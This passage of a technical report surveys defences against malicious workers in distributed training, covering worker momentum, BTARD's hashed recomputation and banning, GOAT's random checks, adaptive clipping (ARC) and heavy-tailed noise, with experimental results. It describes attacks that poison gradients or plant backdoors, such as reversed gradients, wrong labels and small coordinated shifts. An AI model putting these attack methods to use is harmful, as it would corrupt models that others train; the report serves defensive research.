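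The remedy is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients, the same kind AdamW keeps, instead of its latest gradient. With a decay rate β of 0.9, this averages over roughly the last ten gradients. Random noise partly cancels, which cuts the honest workers' standard deviation about threefold, but a constant push from the attackers stays the same size. A push of one standard deviation becomes more than three, so the attackers have to weaken it or stand out. In a CIFAR-10 test with five attackers among 25 workers, centred clipping with momentum kept accuracy very close to that of a run without attackers.

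Memory of past gradients can slow recovery from an attack. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) considers workers that switch between honest and hostile behaviour, and points out that a worker's earlier misbehaviour can still affect what it sends after it turns honest. The effect of one corrupt gradient fades to a hundredth of its initial size in about 44 steps at β = 0.9, as in the AdamW example, but takes about 460 steps at β = 0.99.

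### Recomputing a random peer's gradient

BTARD deals with repeated attacks by finding the attackers and banning them. In this protocol, Gorbunov and colleagues use clipping against large changes to the gradient and recomputation against a series of small ones.

At each training step, every one of the sixteen peers computes a gradient and splits it into sixteen parts. Before sending the parts, the peer publishes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes. The first peer then collects everyone's first part, combines them by centred clipping and sends back the result. The second peer does the same with the second parts, and so on. This way, no peer has to receive all sixteen gradients in full, which a central server would have to do.

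Some of the peers doing the combining are attackers, so the others need to check their work, which they do with the fixed-point equation. In the example with gradients of 0, 1 and 8, the clipped differences from the correct answer of 1.5 add up to zero. If the combining peer had reported 2.5, the clipped differences would have been −2, −1.5 and 2, which add up to −1.5. Real gradient parts are long vectors, and publishing the differences in full would take too much communication. Instead, the peers draw a random direction after the combining peer has committed to its answer. Each peer publishes one number, the component of its own clipped difference along that direction, and these numbers must add up to zero.

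Attackers could publish false numbers that give the right sum, or send false gradients. To catch this, the peers hold a lottery after every step that picks one or more validators and a target for each. Every peer publishes the hash of a secret random string, then reveals the string, and the combined strings decide the outcome. The hashes prevent peers from changing their strings after seeing the others, so attackers can't predict which steps are safe to attack.

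A public random seed determines which examples each peer trains on. The validator uses the target's seed to recompute the target's gradient, then compares its hash with the one the target published. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses the target, and all the other peers repeat the calculation. They ban the target if the accusation is true and the validator if it is false, so attackers can't use accusations to remove honest peers or to keep everyone recomputing gradients.

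Some violations, such as a message that never arrives, are visible only to the victim. In that case, a peer can remove another peer but must leave too. Attackers gain nothing by abusing this rule while they are in the minority, because each use removes at least one attacker and at most one honest peer. If seven of sixteen peers are attackers, removing one attacker and one honest peer leaves six attackers among fourteen peers, a slightly smaller share.

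With one validator per step, the chance that an honest peer checks one of the seven attackers is 7/16 × 9/15, or about 26%. It falls as attackers are banned, to 10% for the last one. If all seven attack at every step, the protocol should take about 37 steps on average to remove them. Limiting the total damage requires both clipping and bans, because an unclipped attack could wreck the model in the first step, before any check, and clipped attacks could continue for the whole run if attackers were never banned. Gorbunov and colleagues prove that when the required accuracy is high enough, training with attackers needs about as many steps as training without them.

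Comparing hashes requires different machines to produce exactly the same gradient, since a rounding difference in the last digit changes the hash. The language-model tests used cloud machines with identical GPUs. Exact matches might be harder to get among volunteers with different hardware.

### Random checks with trusted hardware

*GOAT* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2020) had already used the same combination for customers who rent GPUs from a cloud provider they don't trust. It relies on a protected area of the main processor that the provider can't tamper with. Because this area is too slow to train a large network, the untrusted GPU computes the gradients, while the protected area clips every one, updates the model and recomputes a random selection of steps.

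If an attacker corrupts k steps and the system checks each with probability q, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Checking a tenth of the steps catches an attacker who needs 66 corrupt steps 99.9% of the time, but one who needs only five just 41% of the time. Clipping makes random checks worthwhile by forcing the attacker to corrupt more steps. For a run of B steps in which a share c is corrupt, Asvadishirehjini and colleagues calculate that detection with probability p requires a checking rate of

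q > (1/B) · (log(1 − p)/log(1 − c) − 1)

With 100,000 steps, 0.5% of them corrupt, and a target of 99.9%, checking about 1.4% of steps is enough.

Asvadishirehjini and colleagues tested random checking, with gradients clipped to a very narrow range, against attackers who tried to plant backdoors in image classifiers. Attacks at randomly chosen steps failed. To succeed, the attacker had to keep poisoning batches until the backdoor worked, and start again whenever further honest training weakened it. The best time to attack was usually after the model had learned its main task but before the learning rate became very small. The researchers estimate that random checking makes training 2 to 20 times faster than running everything in the protected area.

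They also tested how tight clipping affects honest training. They trained 30 ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10 without any attack, using two learning rates and either no clipping or a threshold of 0.001 or 0.0005. At a learning rate of 0.1, the clipped networks ended very close to the unclipped ones, usually slightly below. The gap was larger at 0.01, which makes sense because every clipped step is ten times shorter. An operator who adds tight clipping may therefore need to raise the learning rate, which weakens the protection somewhat.

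In *GOAT*, if a check fails, the protected area does not sign the finished model, and the customer has to train again. BTARD instead bans the attacker and continues training from the damaged model, so the severity of the damage matters.

### How quickly an image classifier recovered

Gorbunov and colleagues first trained a ResNet-18 classifier on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps, using a setup that normally reaches 93.5% accuracy. They compared a weak threshold of 10, which clipped almost nothing in normal training, with a strong threshold of 1, which clipped about half of the gradient parts. Without an attack, the strong threshold lowered final accuracy by 0.6% on average, and the weak one raised it by 0.1%, probably by chance.

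Seven peers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step until the others banned them. The researchers tried several attacks:

- reversing the attackers' own gradients and multiplying them by 1,000
- sending equally enlarged vectors in one shared random direction
- training on wrong labels
- sending gradients that were 1,000 steps out of date
- sending a reversed, shrunken copy of the average honest gradient
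- using the small coordinated shift from *A Little Is Enough*

A simple check on gradient norms would have immediately exposed the enlarged gradients, but Gorbunov and colleagues deliberately left it out to test the effect of clipping.

The protocol usually removed all seven attackers within 150 steps. With strong clipping and one validator, the model recovered from every attack except the small coordinated shift, which required a second validator. Under weak clipping, the two attacks with enlarged gradients did the most damage. The small example above shows the same pattern. With a large push, the attackers moved the result by 7.8 at a threshold of 10 and by 1.8 at a threshold of 1, but with a small push they moved it further at the threshold of 1.

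Adding a second validator removes attackers roughly twice as fast, so they have about half as long to add up small pushes. It also raises the share of the group's computation used for checking from a sixteenth to an eighth, because each validator checks another peer's gradient instead of computing a new one.

Bans were essential to recovery. Most attacks defeated the comparison runs, which used a trusted server with centred clipping or a median but no bans. The coordinate-wise median failed even without an attack. Clipping's contribution is harder to measure because no test combined bans with plain averaging. The difference between the two thresholds is the best evidence that clipping matters.

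Strong clipping with two validators was still enough when the attack began at step 10,000, closer to the end of training. With three attackers instead of seven, the damage was much smaller, and one validator was enough at either clipping threshold.

In the third variation, seven peers attacked only at every tenth step and lasted about ten times longer before being banned. A random check exposes an attacker only if it covers a step on which the attacker cheated, so each attacker still cheated on about the same number of steps. But the model had nine honest steps after each hostile one, so the peak damage was lower. One validator was enough at either threshold.

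With a threshold of 1 and no attack, centred clipping always converged within 50 passes, and stopping earlier lowered the final accuracy. Karimireddy and colleagues had found one pass sufficient in their own tests. A single pass can move the result by at most τ from the reference, so it works only when the reference is already close to the right answer.

### How quickly a language model recovered

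The second set of tests used ALBERT-large, a compact language model that reuses the same weights in every layer. Sixteen cloud machines trained it on text from Wikipedia, with clipping thresholds of 0.25 and 0.125. Without an attack, clipping raised the loss by at most 1.3%. Seven of the sixteen peers attacked from step 1,000 or step 5,000, with one validator checking. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model returned to its earlier loss much faster than it had first reached it. It recovered faster with the stronger clipping.

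This result favours strong clipping more than it should. Gorbunov and colleagues left out the small coordinated shift, the attack that strong clipping handled worst on CIFAR-10, because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication in every step. They did include enlarged attacks, which a tight threshold handles best. The runs also clipped the whole gradient to a maximum length of 1, as the original ALBERT training did, so they don't isolate the effect of centred clipping.

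The clearest recovery times come from a larger test with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious. Four validators checked each step, the same share of the group as in the smaller test. Gorbunov and colleagues chose the two most damaging attacks from that smaller test and ran each once. When the attackers began reversing their gradients at step 5,000, the loss peaked about 20 steps later. An attack in a random direction from step 1,000 did less damage at its worst but lasted longer. In both runs, the protocol banned all 31 attackers within 100 to 150 steps, and the loss returned to its original curve after about 150.

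The model therefore recovered almost as soon as the last attacker was gone. A step took about 29 seconds in the sixteen-machine runs, so 150 steps would take a little over an hour. The damage probably stayed limited because the protocol removed many of the attackers in the first few dozen steps, while honest peers kept contributing to every update.

Centred clipping added less than 3% to the time per step in normal training and less than 4% during an attack, even on an ordinary processor. It needed two to three times as many passes during an attack as in normal training.

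All these runs date from 2022 or earlier, and both models are tiny compared with the 375-billion-parameter *K2-Horizon*. A larger model could take longer to recover, or fail to recover, if an attack pushed it into a region where its loss was unstable. The tests also don't show whether a backdoor would have survived, because all the attacks were meant to make the model worse.

### Attackers who return under new names

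Banning an attacker does little good if they can rejoin a minute later. Open projects also face Sybil attacks, in which one person registers many identities to gain a majority. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest putting newcomers on probation. A new peer computes gradients that validators may check, but the other peers leave these gradients out of the average until the newcomer has passed T checks. If any of its gradients is missing or fails a check, its attempt to join ends.

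Because of probation, the number of trusted identities an attacker can hold depends mostly on computing power. Suppose an attacker has one GPU and divides it equally between two identities, so that each can do only half of the required work. With T = 10, each identity passes all its checks with a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, so the attacker does better to run one identity honestly. Attackers do have a small advantage, because they can approve one another without doing the calculation.

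The probation period should be long enough for the model to recover from one attack and make some progress before the same attacker can launch another. Gorbunov and colleagues compared recovery times across their tests to choose its length. With almost half the peers malicious, a probation of 10% of the training run would be more than three times as long as the worst recovery. For the 25,000-step image classifier, that probation is 2,500 steps, so the worst recovery took less than about 830. With about a fifth of the peers malicious, 1% of the run, or 250 steps, would be enough.

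An attacker willing to do honest work throughout each probation can attack again after it ends, and the proofs no longer apply. Gorbunov and colleagues describe probation as a heuristic and did not run a training experiment with returning attackers.

### When honest peers have different data

The strong results above depend on every peer drawing examples from the same dataset. When honest workers hold different data, their gradients differ in ways that averaging over time can't remove, and attackers can make malicious gradients look like part of that variation. Gorbunov and colleagues cite a proof that no method can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate model in this setting, even with a trusted server. Random checks would also fail if the data were private, because a validator couldn't repeat a peer's gradient calculation.

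Centred clipping has a further weakness in this setting. Wang, Sheng and colleagues showed in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (July 2026) that it gives a biased answer even when it starts from the true honest average. At that point the honest workers' differences from the average cancel, but each distant attacker still contributes a pull of length τ. If the attackers all pull the same way, the result moves towards them until the honest workers' opposing pull balances theirs.

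For the threshold that theory prescribes, Wang and colleagues work out the distance D between the result and the honest average. When all the attackers pull in one direction and all the honest gradients lie equally far from their average, it is

D² = V · δ/(1 − 2δ)

where δ is the attackers' share, up to a third, and V is the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean. With 10% attackers, D is about 0.35 times the typical honest distance, and with 30% it is about 0.87 times. Very different data makes V large, and the bias can build up over many rounds.

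Wang and colleagues also extend the guarantee for centred clipping from 10% attackers to any share below half, but the guarantee weakens quickly as that share grows. Their bound on the squared error is V when 10% of workers are malicious and about 223 times V when seven in sixteen are. BTARD's success with seven attackers is therefore due more to the bans than to any guarantee for the clipping rule.

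Their remedy is to drop distant gradients instead of clipping them:

v ← v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v), counting only workers with ‖gᵢ − v‖ ≤ τ

The two rules differ because they minimise different penalties. Centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a worker's distance up to τ and in proportion to the distance after that, so a distant attacker always pulls the result towards itself. The new rule uses a truncated-quadratic loss, which is flat beyond τ, so a distant attacker has no pull. In the earlier example with nine honest peers, starting at 0 with a threshold of 3, attackers who send 1,000 would have no effect. Those who send 1.2 would still move the result to 0.53, because they are within the threshold.

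In their experiments, Wang and colleagues sorted half of the MNIST data and 40% of the CIFAR-10 data by label before distributing it, so that clients held different mixtures of classes. They represented centred clipping by its Huber equivalent.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST, 7 of 20 hostile: centred clipping | Truncated-quadratic | CIFAR-10, 4 of 25 hostile: centred clipping | Truncated-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
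| Reversed average gradient, enlarged | 81.5 | 96.5 | 42.2 | 68.2 |
| Each attacker's own gradient reversed | 9.8 | 95.4 | 59.8 | 68.4 |
| Wrong labels | 86.9 | 96.8 | 67.1 | 71.5 |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 94.3 | 91.5 | 70.7 | 69.1 |

Dropping outliers helped a lot against some attacks and was slightly worse against the small coordinated shift. Unlike clipping, it also risks losing rare but valuable data, because it completely ignores any worker whose gradient exceeds the threshold. The choice of threshold therefore matters even more for dropping than for clipping.

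## Setting the threshold from the gradients themselves

In these tests, operators picked most of the thresholds before training and never changed them. A fixed threshold is easy to enforce, but the right value depends on the norms of honest gradients, which vary from step to step and from worker to worker. Several newer methods therefore recompute the threshold from the incoming gradients, but some of those gradients come from the attacker.

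### Why fixed thresholds fail

Gradients usually shrink as a model improves, so a fixed threshold becomes looser as training goes on. Setting it low enough for the end of the run would slow early training. If honest gradients fall from length 4 to 0.1, a threshold of 0.1 makes the early steps forty times shorter.

One remedy is to lower the threshold on a schedule, as Panda and colleagues did. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) lists variants that designers have tried in private training, where they clip each example's gradient. These include a threshold that falls linearly to half its starting value, one that follows a quantile of the gradients' lengths, and one that uses the 90th percentile measured on public data. The drawback of a schedule is that the threshold keeps falling even if an attack makes the honest gradients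 grow again.

Gradient lengths can also differ more than tenfold between layers of the same transformer, according to *Gradient Shaping Beyond Clipping*. Like *Reactive Optimizers*, it sets a separate threshold for each part of the model, based on that part's recent gradients. This works for random noise, but an attacker whose gradients count towards the threshold could raise it a little at every step.

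Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test of fixed thresholds against attackers in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*. They trained an MNIST digit classifier with 15 workers, three or four of them hostile, and tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. They also varied heterogeneity, the difference between honest workers' data. In the extreme case, they sorted the images by digit and gave each honest worker a consecutive slice, so each saw only one or two digits.

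None of the four thresholds worked in every setting. A threshold of 2 was the best when heterogeneity was high and three workers were hostile, but accuracy at that threshold fell below 50% with a fourth attacker. It also collapsed when heterogeneity was extreme, and 20 became the better choice. At a threshold of 2, training withstood attackers who reversed the honest average but failed completely against attackers who trained on wrong labels.

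Much of this happened because honest gradients under attack grew longer as heterogeneity increased, so a threshold of 2 removed more of the honest signal. For example, a worker that holds all the 7s sends a long gradient when the model is getting 7s wrong, and clipping weakens that correction. An operator can't easily plan for this, because the server has no access to the workers' data or the attackers' intentions.

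### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Allouah and colleagues propose Adaptive Robust Clipping, or ARC, which needs only the number of workers n and the largest number of attackers f that the operator wants to withstand. At each step, the server sorts the gradients by length and computes

k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. It then clips the k longest gradients to the length of the next longest, the one in position k + 1. A robust aggregation rule, such as the trimmed mean, combines the results.

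For example, take ten workers and f = 2. Then 2 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, so k = 3. Suppose the gradients have these lengths, the two longest being hostile:

500, 400, 9, 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1

The fourth longest gradient has length 5, so the server shortens the gradients of length 500, 400 and 9 to 5 and leaves the rest unchanged. If the attackers had instead sent gradients of length 1, the sorted list would begin 9, 5, 4, 4, so the threshold would be 4. The server would then shorten two honest gradients and no hostile ones. Attackers who keep their gradients short therefore make the rule clip honest gradients a little more.

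The formula ensures that k is at least f, so the k + 1 longest gradients include at least one honest one, and no hostile gradient can be longer than the longest honest one after clipping. It also keeps k below n − f, the number of honest workers, so at least one honest gradient is always left unclipped. Sorting the n lengths takes almost no time, and the server already has to compute them for fixed clipping.

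FLAME clips updates to the median length, which can leave a hostile update longer than many honest ones. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) therefore cuts any update above its limit to the smallest length in the round. This rule is stricter but easier to abuse. An attacker who sends an update of almost zero length could shrink every long honest update to almost nothing, unless a filter removed the tiny update first. Under ARC, a tiny gradient only moves the threshold down by one place in the ordered list of lengths.

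### Why the guarantee survives

The usual way to measure an aggregation rule is to compare its error with the natural spread of the honest gradients. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n gradients and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S)

where x̄ is the average of the group. The group could be the honest workers, and since the server can't identify them, the inequality has to hold for every group of that size. A small κ means that the result stays close to the honest average. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is a third for three attackers among 15 workers.

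Clipping at a fixed threshold C destroys this property, whatever rule follows it. Allouah and colleagues prove this with a simple case in which all the honest gradients are identical and have length 2C. Their spread is zero, so a robust rule must return exactly their common value. But clipping halves each gradient first, so the rule returns half that value, and no κ permits any error when the spread is zero.

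That error is fairly harmless, since a step of half the length in the right direction still makes progress. The proof shows only that no general guarantee is possible. In the experiments, the damage occurred when honest gradients differed from one another and clipping also changed the direction of their average.

ARC avoids the problem because it always leaves at least one honest gradient unclipped. If clipping changes other honest gradients a lot, they must have been far from the unclipped one to begin with. Suppose three honest gradients are 1, 5 and 5, and clipping cuts both 5s to 1. The average falls from 3.67 to 1, a squared error of 7.1. The spread of the original gradients, measured as their average squared distance from 3.67, is 3.6, so the error is twice the spread. In general, the squared error is at most the spread times the number of clipped honest gradients, divided by the number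 of unclipped ones.

For ARC that ratio is at most 2f/(n − 2f), and Allouah and colleagues prove that adding ARC to an (f, κ)-robust rule gives one that is

(f, κ + 2f/(n − 2f))-robust

Since κ is at least f/(n − 2f), the new coefficient is at most 3κ. The ARC paper's claim that there is "no downside to incorporating ARC" is slightly too strong, because the guarantee can be three times looser, and with n = 15 and f = 3 the server shortens up to four gradients at every step even when nobody is attacking.

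### What a good starting point adds

A guarantee that gets looser can't explain why ARC improves accuracy. The explanation Allouah and colleagues offer depends on where training starts, and on a standard measure of heterogeneity called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity. Honest workers satisfy it if, at every setting of the model,

average of ‖∇Lᵢ − ∇L‖² ≤ G² + B²‖∇L‖²

Here ∇Lᵢ is honest worker i's gradient on all its data, and ∇L is the average of the honest workers' gradients. G limits how much these gradients can differ when their average is zero, and B limits how much that difference can grow with the size of the average.

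Both limit what any defence can achieve. Training can withstand attackers only while their share is below 1/(2 + B²), known as the breakdown point. With B = 0 that is a half, with B = 1 a third, and with B = 2 a sixth. Below the breakdown point, some error remains however long training continues. The squared length of the final gradient can't be guaranteed to fall below

¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

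With 15 workers and B = 1, this floor is 0.125G² for three attackers and 0.33G² for four, and there is no guarantee for five.

These limits allow for the worst possible starting point. ARC does better from a good starting point because its output is never longer than the longest honest gradient, which isn't true of the usual robust rules. Suppose two honest workers send (0, 1) and (1, 0), and an attacker sends (1, 1). Without clipping, the coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which has length 1.41, although both honest gradients have length 1. With n = 3 and f = 1, ARC first clips the attacker's gradient to (0.71, 0.71), so the median becomes (0.71, 0.71), which has length 1. For rules that can return a vector longer than any of their inputs, the server also clips the output.

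If the aggregated gradient is never longer than the longest honest gradient, each step can multiply the length of the longest honest gradient by at most 1 + γL, where γ is the learning rate and L limits the curvature of the loss. A run that starts with small gradients therefore stays out of the regions where the term B²‖∇L‖² becomes large and attackers can exploit the differences between honest gradients. Allouah and colleagues prove that this can bring the error below the usual lower bound and raises the breakdown point to a half.

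The theorem explains the experiments less well than it seems to. It guarantees an error below the floor only when the attackers' share is within about 0.16% of the breakdown point, which requires more than 2,560 workers for B = 1. When the attackers' share is between the old breakdown point and one half, the guaranteed limit on the squared gradient is at least 320G² for B = 1. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence that it matters in practice comes from the experiments.

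### How much accuracy it saves

In the main tests on MNIST and FashionMNIST, ten honest workers trained a small convolutional network for 1,000 steps alongside one to nine attackers. The CIFAR-10 tests used 16 honest workers and one attacker, and ran for 2,000 steps. Honest workers sent momentum instead of raw gradients. Smaller values of a parameter α made the data more heterogeneous by concentrating each worker's examples in fewer classes.

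The attackers used five methods: reversing the honest average, sending a rescaled copy of it, training on wrong labels, copying one honest worker, and the small coordinated shift from *A Little Is Enough*. For the rescaled copy and the shift, they searched at every step for the most damaging strength. Allouah and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy during each run, then took the lowest of these figures across the five attacks. Using the lowest figure makes the test strict, since an operator can't choose the attack, but scoring each run by its highest accuracy is generous because it hides any later collapse.

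Every run, with or without ARC, used nearest-neighbour mixing before aggregation. This step replaces each gradient with the average of the n − f gradients closest to it, which brings the honest gradients closer together.

| Worst-case accuracy on MNIST, ten honest workers | Without clipping | With ARC |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.5, up to three attackers | About the same as ARC | About the same as no clipping |
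| α = 0.5, seven attackers | Below 40% | Above 80% |
| α = 0.1, one attacker | Below 65% | Just below 98% |
| Extreme heterogeneity, one attacker | About 15% | Above 85% |
| Extreme heterogeneity, three attackers | About 15% | About 70% (trimmed mean) |

A single attacker among 11 workers was thus enough to ruin training when the workers' data differed greatly, even with theoretically optimal aggregation rules. The results on CIFAR-10 were similar. Without attackers, the network reached 76.5% accuracy at α = 0.2 and 70% at α = 0.075.

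| Worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, one attacker in 17 (%) | α = 0.2, no clipping | α = 0.2, ARC | α = 0.075, no clipping | α = 0.075, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum (averages several selected gradients) | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |

The choice of aggregation rule hardly mattered with ARC. Allouah and colleagues also report gains on FashionMNIST, again mostly when there were many attackers or the data differed greatly between workers.

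The comparison between ARC, the adaptive rule, and fixed thresholds used the 15-worker setting. With three attackers and extreme heterogeneity, worst-case accuracy was 75% with ARC and 25% with a fixed threshold of 2. With moderate heterogeneity, ARC, no clipping and fixed thresholds of 2 and 20 all did equally well.

The gain also vanished when training started from poor initial parameters. Allouah and colleagues multiplied the initial parameters by a factor between one and five. At a factor of one and with extreme heterogeneity, ARC raised accuracy by about 70 percentage points. The advantage shrank noticeably at four, and at five accuracy was about 10% with or without ARC. Training at five also failed without any attackers, so that result is due more to the starting point than to the defence.

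ARC's threshold fell as training converged and jumped whenever the honest average grew. This adjustment should avoid the slow recovery that a fixed threshold can cause. Allouah and colleagues didn't stop an attack partway through training to measure how long recovery took, and their attackers were present from the start.

### When the number of attackers is wrong

With ARC, the operator has to estimate how many attackers there might be instead of how long honest gradients are, and an estimate that is too low is dangerous. Suppose two of the ten workers in the earlier example are attackers who send gradients of length 500 and 400, but f is set to 1. Then k is 1, and the server only cuts the 500 to 400. A trimmed mean that drops one value from each end would still include a hostile one. A fixed threshold of 10 would have limited both attackers' gradients to length 10, regardless of the operator's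 estimate.

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, analyse the same mistake for robust aggregation rules in general. If the operator plans for f̂ attackers and there are more, the error can be arbitrarily large. If there are fewer, the guarantee holds but loosens. The best possible κ is then proportional to

f̂/(n − f − f̂)

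With 15 workers and one real attacker, this is 0.08 when the operator plans for one attacker, 0.27 for three and 0.75 for six. Planning for six attackers instead of one therefore raises the limit on the squared error about tenfold. Chen and colleagues advise never underestimating the number of attackers, and overestimating it as little as possible. The operator of an open project, where anyone can join, may have no good basis for an estimate. Adding a generous fixed ceiling to ARC would limit the damage from a wrong guess, but the formal guarantee would not hold whenever honest gradients exceeded the ceiling.

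### Honest gradients that are occasionally huge

Some training data naturally produces very long gradients, which this report has so far mostly treated as signs of an attack or a fault. Noise is heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. For example, if the chance that a gradient exceeds x times some minimum length is x^−1.5, about one gradient in 32 is more than ten times the minimum, and one in a thousand is more than a hundred times. The average length is then finite, but the variance is infinite.

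Infinite variance undermines robust aggregation because the guarantees limit the error to a multiple of the spread of the honest workers' gradients. It also affects every honest worker, whereas robust rules assume that most gradients are sound. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues compared light-tailed and heavy-tailed noise on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was lower under heavy-tailed noise, falling from 56.5% to 46.9% with Krum and from 48.2% to 40.3% with the trimmed mean.

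Their algorithm limits lengths in two places. Each honest client clips its own gradient to a threshold λ, adds it to a running average and sends that average. The server combines the averages with nearest neighbour mixing and a robust rule, then rescales the result m to length 1 and takes the step

w ← w − η · m/‖m‖

The clipping is meant to limit noise from honest clients, and a hostile client can skip it. The robust aggregation rule and the rescaling protect against attackers. The rescaling normalises the combined update so that every step has length η, which limits how far an attacker can move the model but not its direction.

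Tao and colleagues prove how fast this converges. Let δ be the share of hostile clients, T the number of steps and H the typical distance between an honest client's true gradient and the honest average. The tail index h, between 1 and 2, is the highest power of the gradient's length whose average is finite, so a lower h means heavier tails. Apart from constants and logarithms, the average gradient length over the run is at most

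((1/n + √δ)/T)^((h − 1)/(3h − 2)) + √δ · H

Only the first term shrinks with more steps. At h = 2, where the variance is finite, the exponent is a quarter, so halving this term takes 16 times as many steps. At h = 1.5 it takes 32 times as many, and at h = 1.2 it takes 256 times. Attackers also slow training. With ten clients, raising δ from 0 to 0.2 increases 1/n + √δ from 0.1 to 0.55, so the first term takes about five and a half times as many steps to reach the same value. No algorithm can reduce the error in the second term by more than a constant factor. The bound holds with high probability for each run, which matters more to someone paying for one large run than a good average over many.

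Koloskova and colleagues showed that clipping heavy-tailed gradients normally leaves a permanent bias. The proof avoids this bias by raising the threshold λ with the planned length of the run, so that less of the honest signal is lost. At h = 2, a run 16 times as long uses a threshold twice as high, and a slower running average smooths out the extra noise. ARC instead lowers its threshold as training converges and the honest gradients shrink, to keep attackers from sending larger gradients than honest workers do.

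The experiments used ten clients with very different data, two of them hostile. The baseline was an earlier algorithm with the same mixing and aggregation but no clipping.

| Accuracy (%) | MNIST, baseline | MNIST, clipping and normalisation | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, clipping and normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, reversed gradients | 73.0 | 87.4 | 17.6 | 24.6 |
| Trimmed mean, *A Little Is Enough* | 87.8 | 89.9 | 36.2 | 39.9 |
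| Krum, reversed gradients | 89.9 | 94.7 | 44.3 | 48.3 |
| Krum, *A Little Is Enough* | 90.6 | 94.6 | 43.9 | 47.9 |

Most of the gains are modest, and 24.6% is a poor result for ten classes. The network had only one hidden layer, which partly explains the low CIFAR-10 scores. Accuracy rose substantially with a ResNet-18, and the clipped versions were still more accurate. The baseline appears to lack normalisation, so the table doesn't separate the effect of clipping from that of normalisation.

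Clipping the running average of the gradients has the same proven convergence rate as clipping each gradient and performed about as well, though accuracy sometimes fluctuated more when attackers reversed their gradients. Thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 worked best, and accuracy dropped at very small and very large values, so an operator still has to find that range.

### When curvature grows with the gradient

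Most convergence proofs rely on a fixed upper bound on the loss's curvature, which determines the learning rate. In neural networks, though, curvature often grows with the gradient norm. A loss f is (L₀, L₁)-smooth if its curvature is at most L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖, which allows for this growth. Ordinary smoothness is the case L₁ = 0.

Limiting the step size can determine whether a model recovers from an attack. Suppose the loss is x⁴, whose gradient is 4x³, and the learning rate is 0.01. From x = 1, a plain step moves to 0.96. If an attacker has pushed the model to x = 10, the gradient is 4,000, so the next honest step lands at −30 and the one after that at 1,050. From anywhere beyond about 7.1, honest steps move the model further from the minimum. Normalised steps of length 0.1 bring it from 10 back to 1 in 90 steps. In a bowl with constant curvature, limiting the step only slows recovery. On this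 steeper surface, a model pushed past 7.1 can't recover unless the operator limits the step or lowers the learning rate.

Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, prove that such a method also withstands attackers. Workers send momentum, the server combines it with a robust rule, and every step has a length set in advance. After K steps, the smallest expected gradient so far is at most

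a constant/K^(1/4) + 4κζ

where ζ measures heterogeneity and κ is a robustness coefficient like the one above, but defined with plain distances instead of squares. Halving the first term again takes 16 times as many steps. The second vanishes if all honest workers have the same data. Bolatov and colleagues add that the proof extends to heavy-tailed noise with suitable changes to the step length and momentum.

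The proven convergence rate requires very short steps, of length γ₀/(K + 1)^(3/4). In a run of 10,000 steps, each is about a thousandth of γ₀, so the whole run can cover a distance of only about 10γ₀. Bolatov and colleagues used longer steps in their experiments, which shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the step number. The theorem doesn't cover these steps.

The experiments used 20 workers, three of them hostile. On MNIST digits sorted by label, with attackers who reversed their gradients, normalised training reached about 86% accuracy. Ordinary momentum reached 77% to 79% with a constant learning rate and 82% with a decreasing one. The methods performed about equally well against wrong labels and against attackers who behaved honestly for 50 steps before reversing the honest average. On a ten-dimensional version of the x⁴ loss, the final gradient was about half as long with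 normalisation as with ordinary momentum.

They also trained a language model of about 400,000 parameters to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Normalised training ended with a perplexity between 10.1 and 10.7 under every combination of three attacks and three aggregation rules, compared with a range of about 10 to 12 across all methods. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and the best rate varied between settings. Normalisation removes the clipping threshold, but the operator then has to choose the length of every step.

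## Clipping when attackers are briefly the majority or gradients arrive one at a time

The median, the trimmed mean and similar rules need honest workers to outnumber attackers in every round. If the server samples only a few workers at a time, attackers can outnumber honest workers in some rounds even when most workers overall are honest. In asynchronous training, the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives, so it never has a group of gradients to compare. Clipping can still limit the damage in both settings, but it usually needs to be combined with another mechanism.

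### A malicious majority by chance

Suppose 5 of 20 workers are malicious and the server picks 4 at random in each round. There are 4,845 possible groups of four. Of these, 10 × 15 = 150 contain exactly three attackers, because there are 10 ways to choose three of the five attackers and 15 ways to choose the honest worker.

| Attackers among the four | Number of groups | Share of rounds |
|---|---|---|
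| 0 | 1,365 | 28.2% |
| 1 | 2,275 | 47.0% |
| 2 | 1,050 | 21.7% |
| 3 | 150 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.1% |

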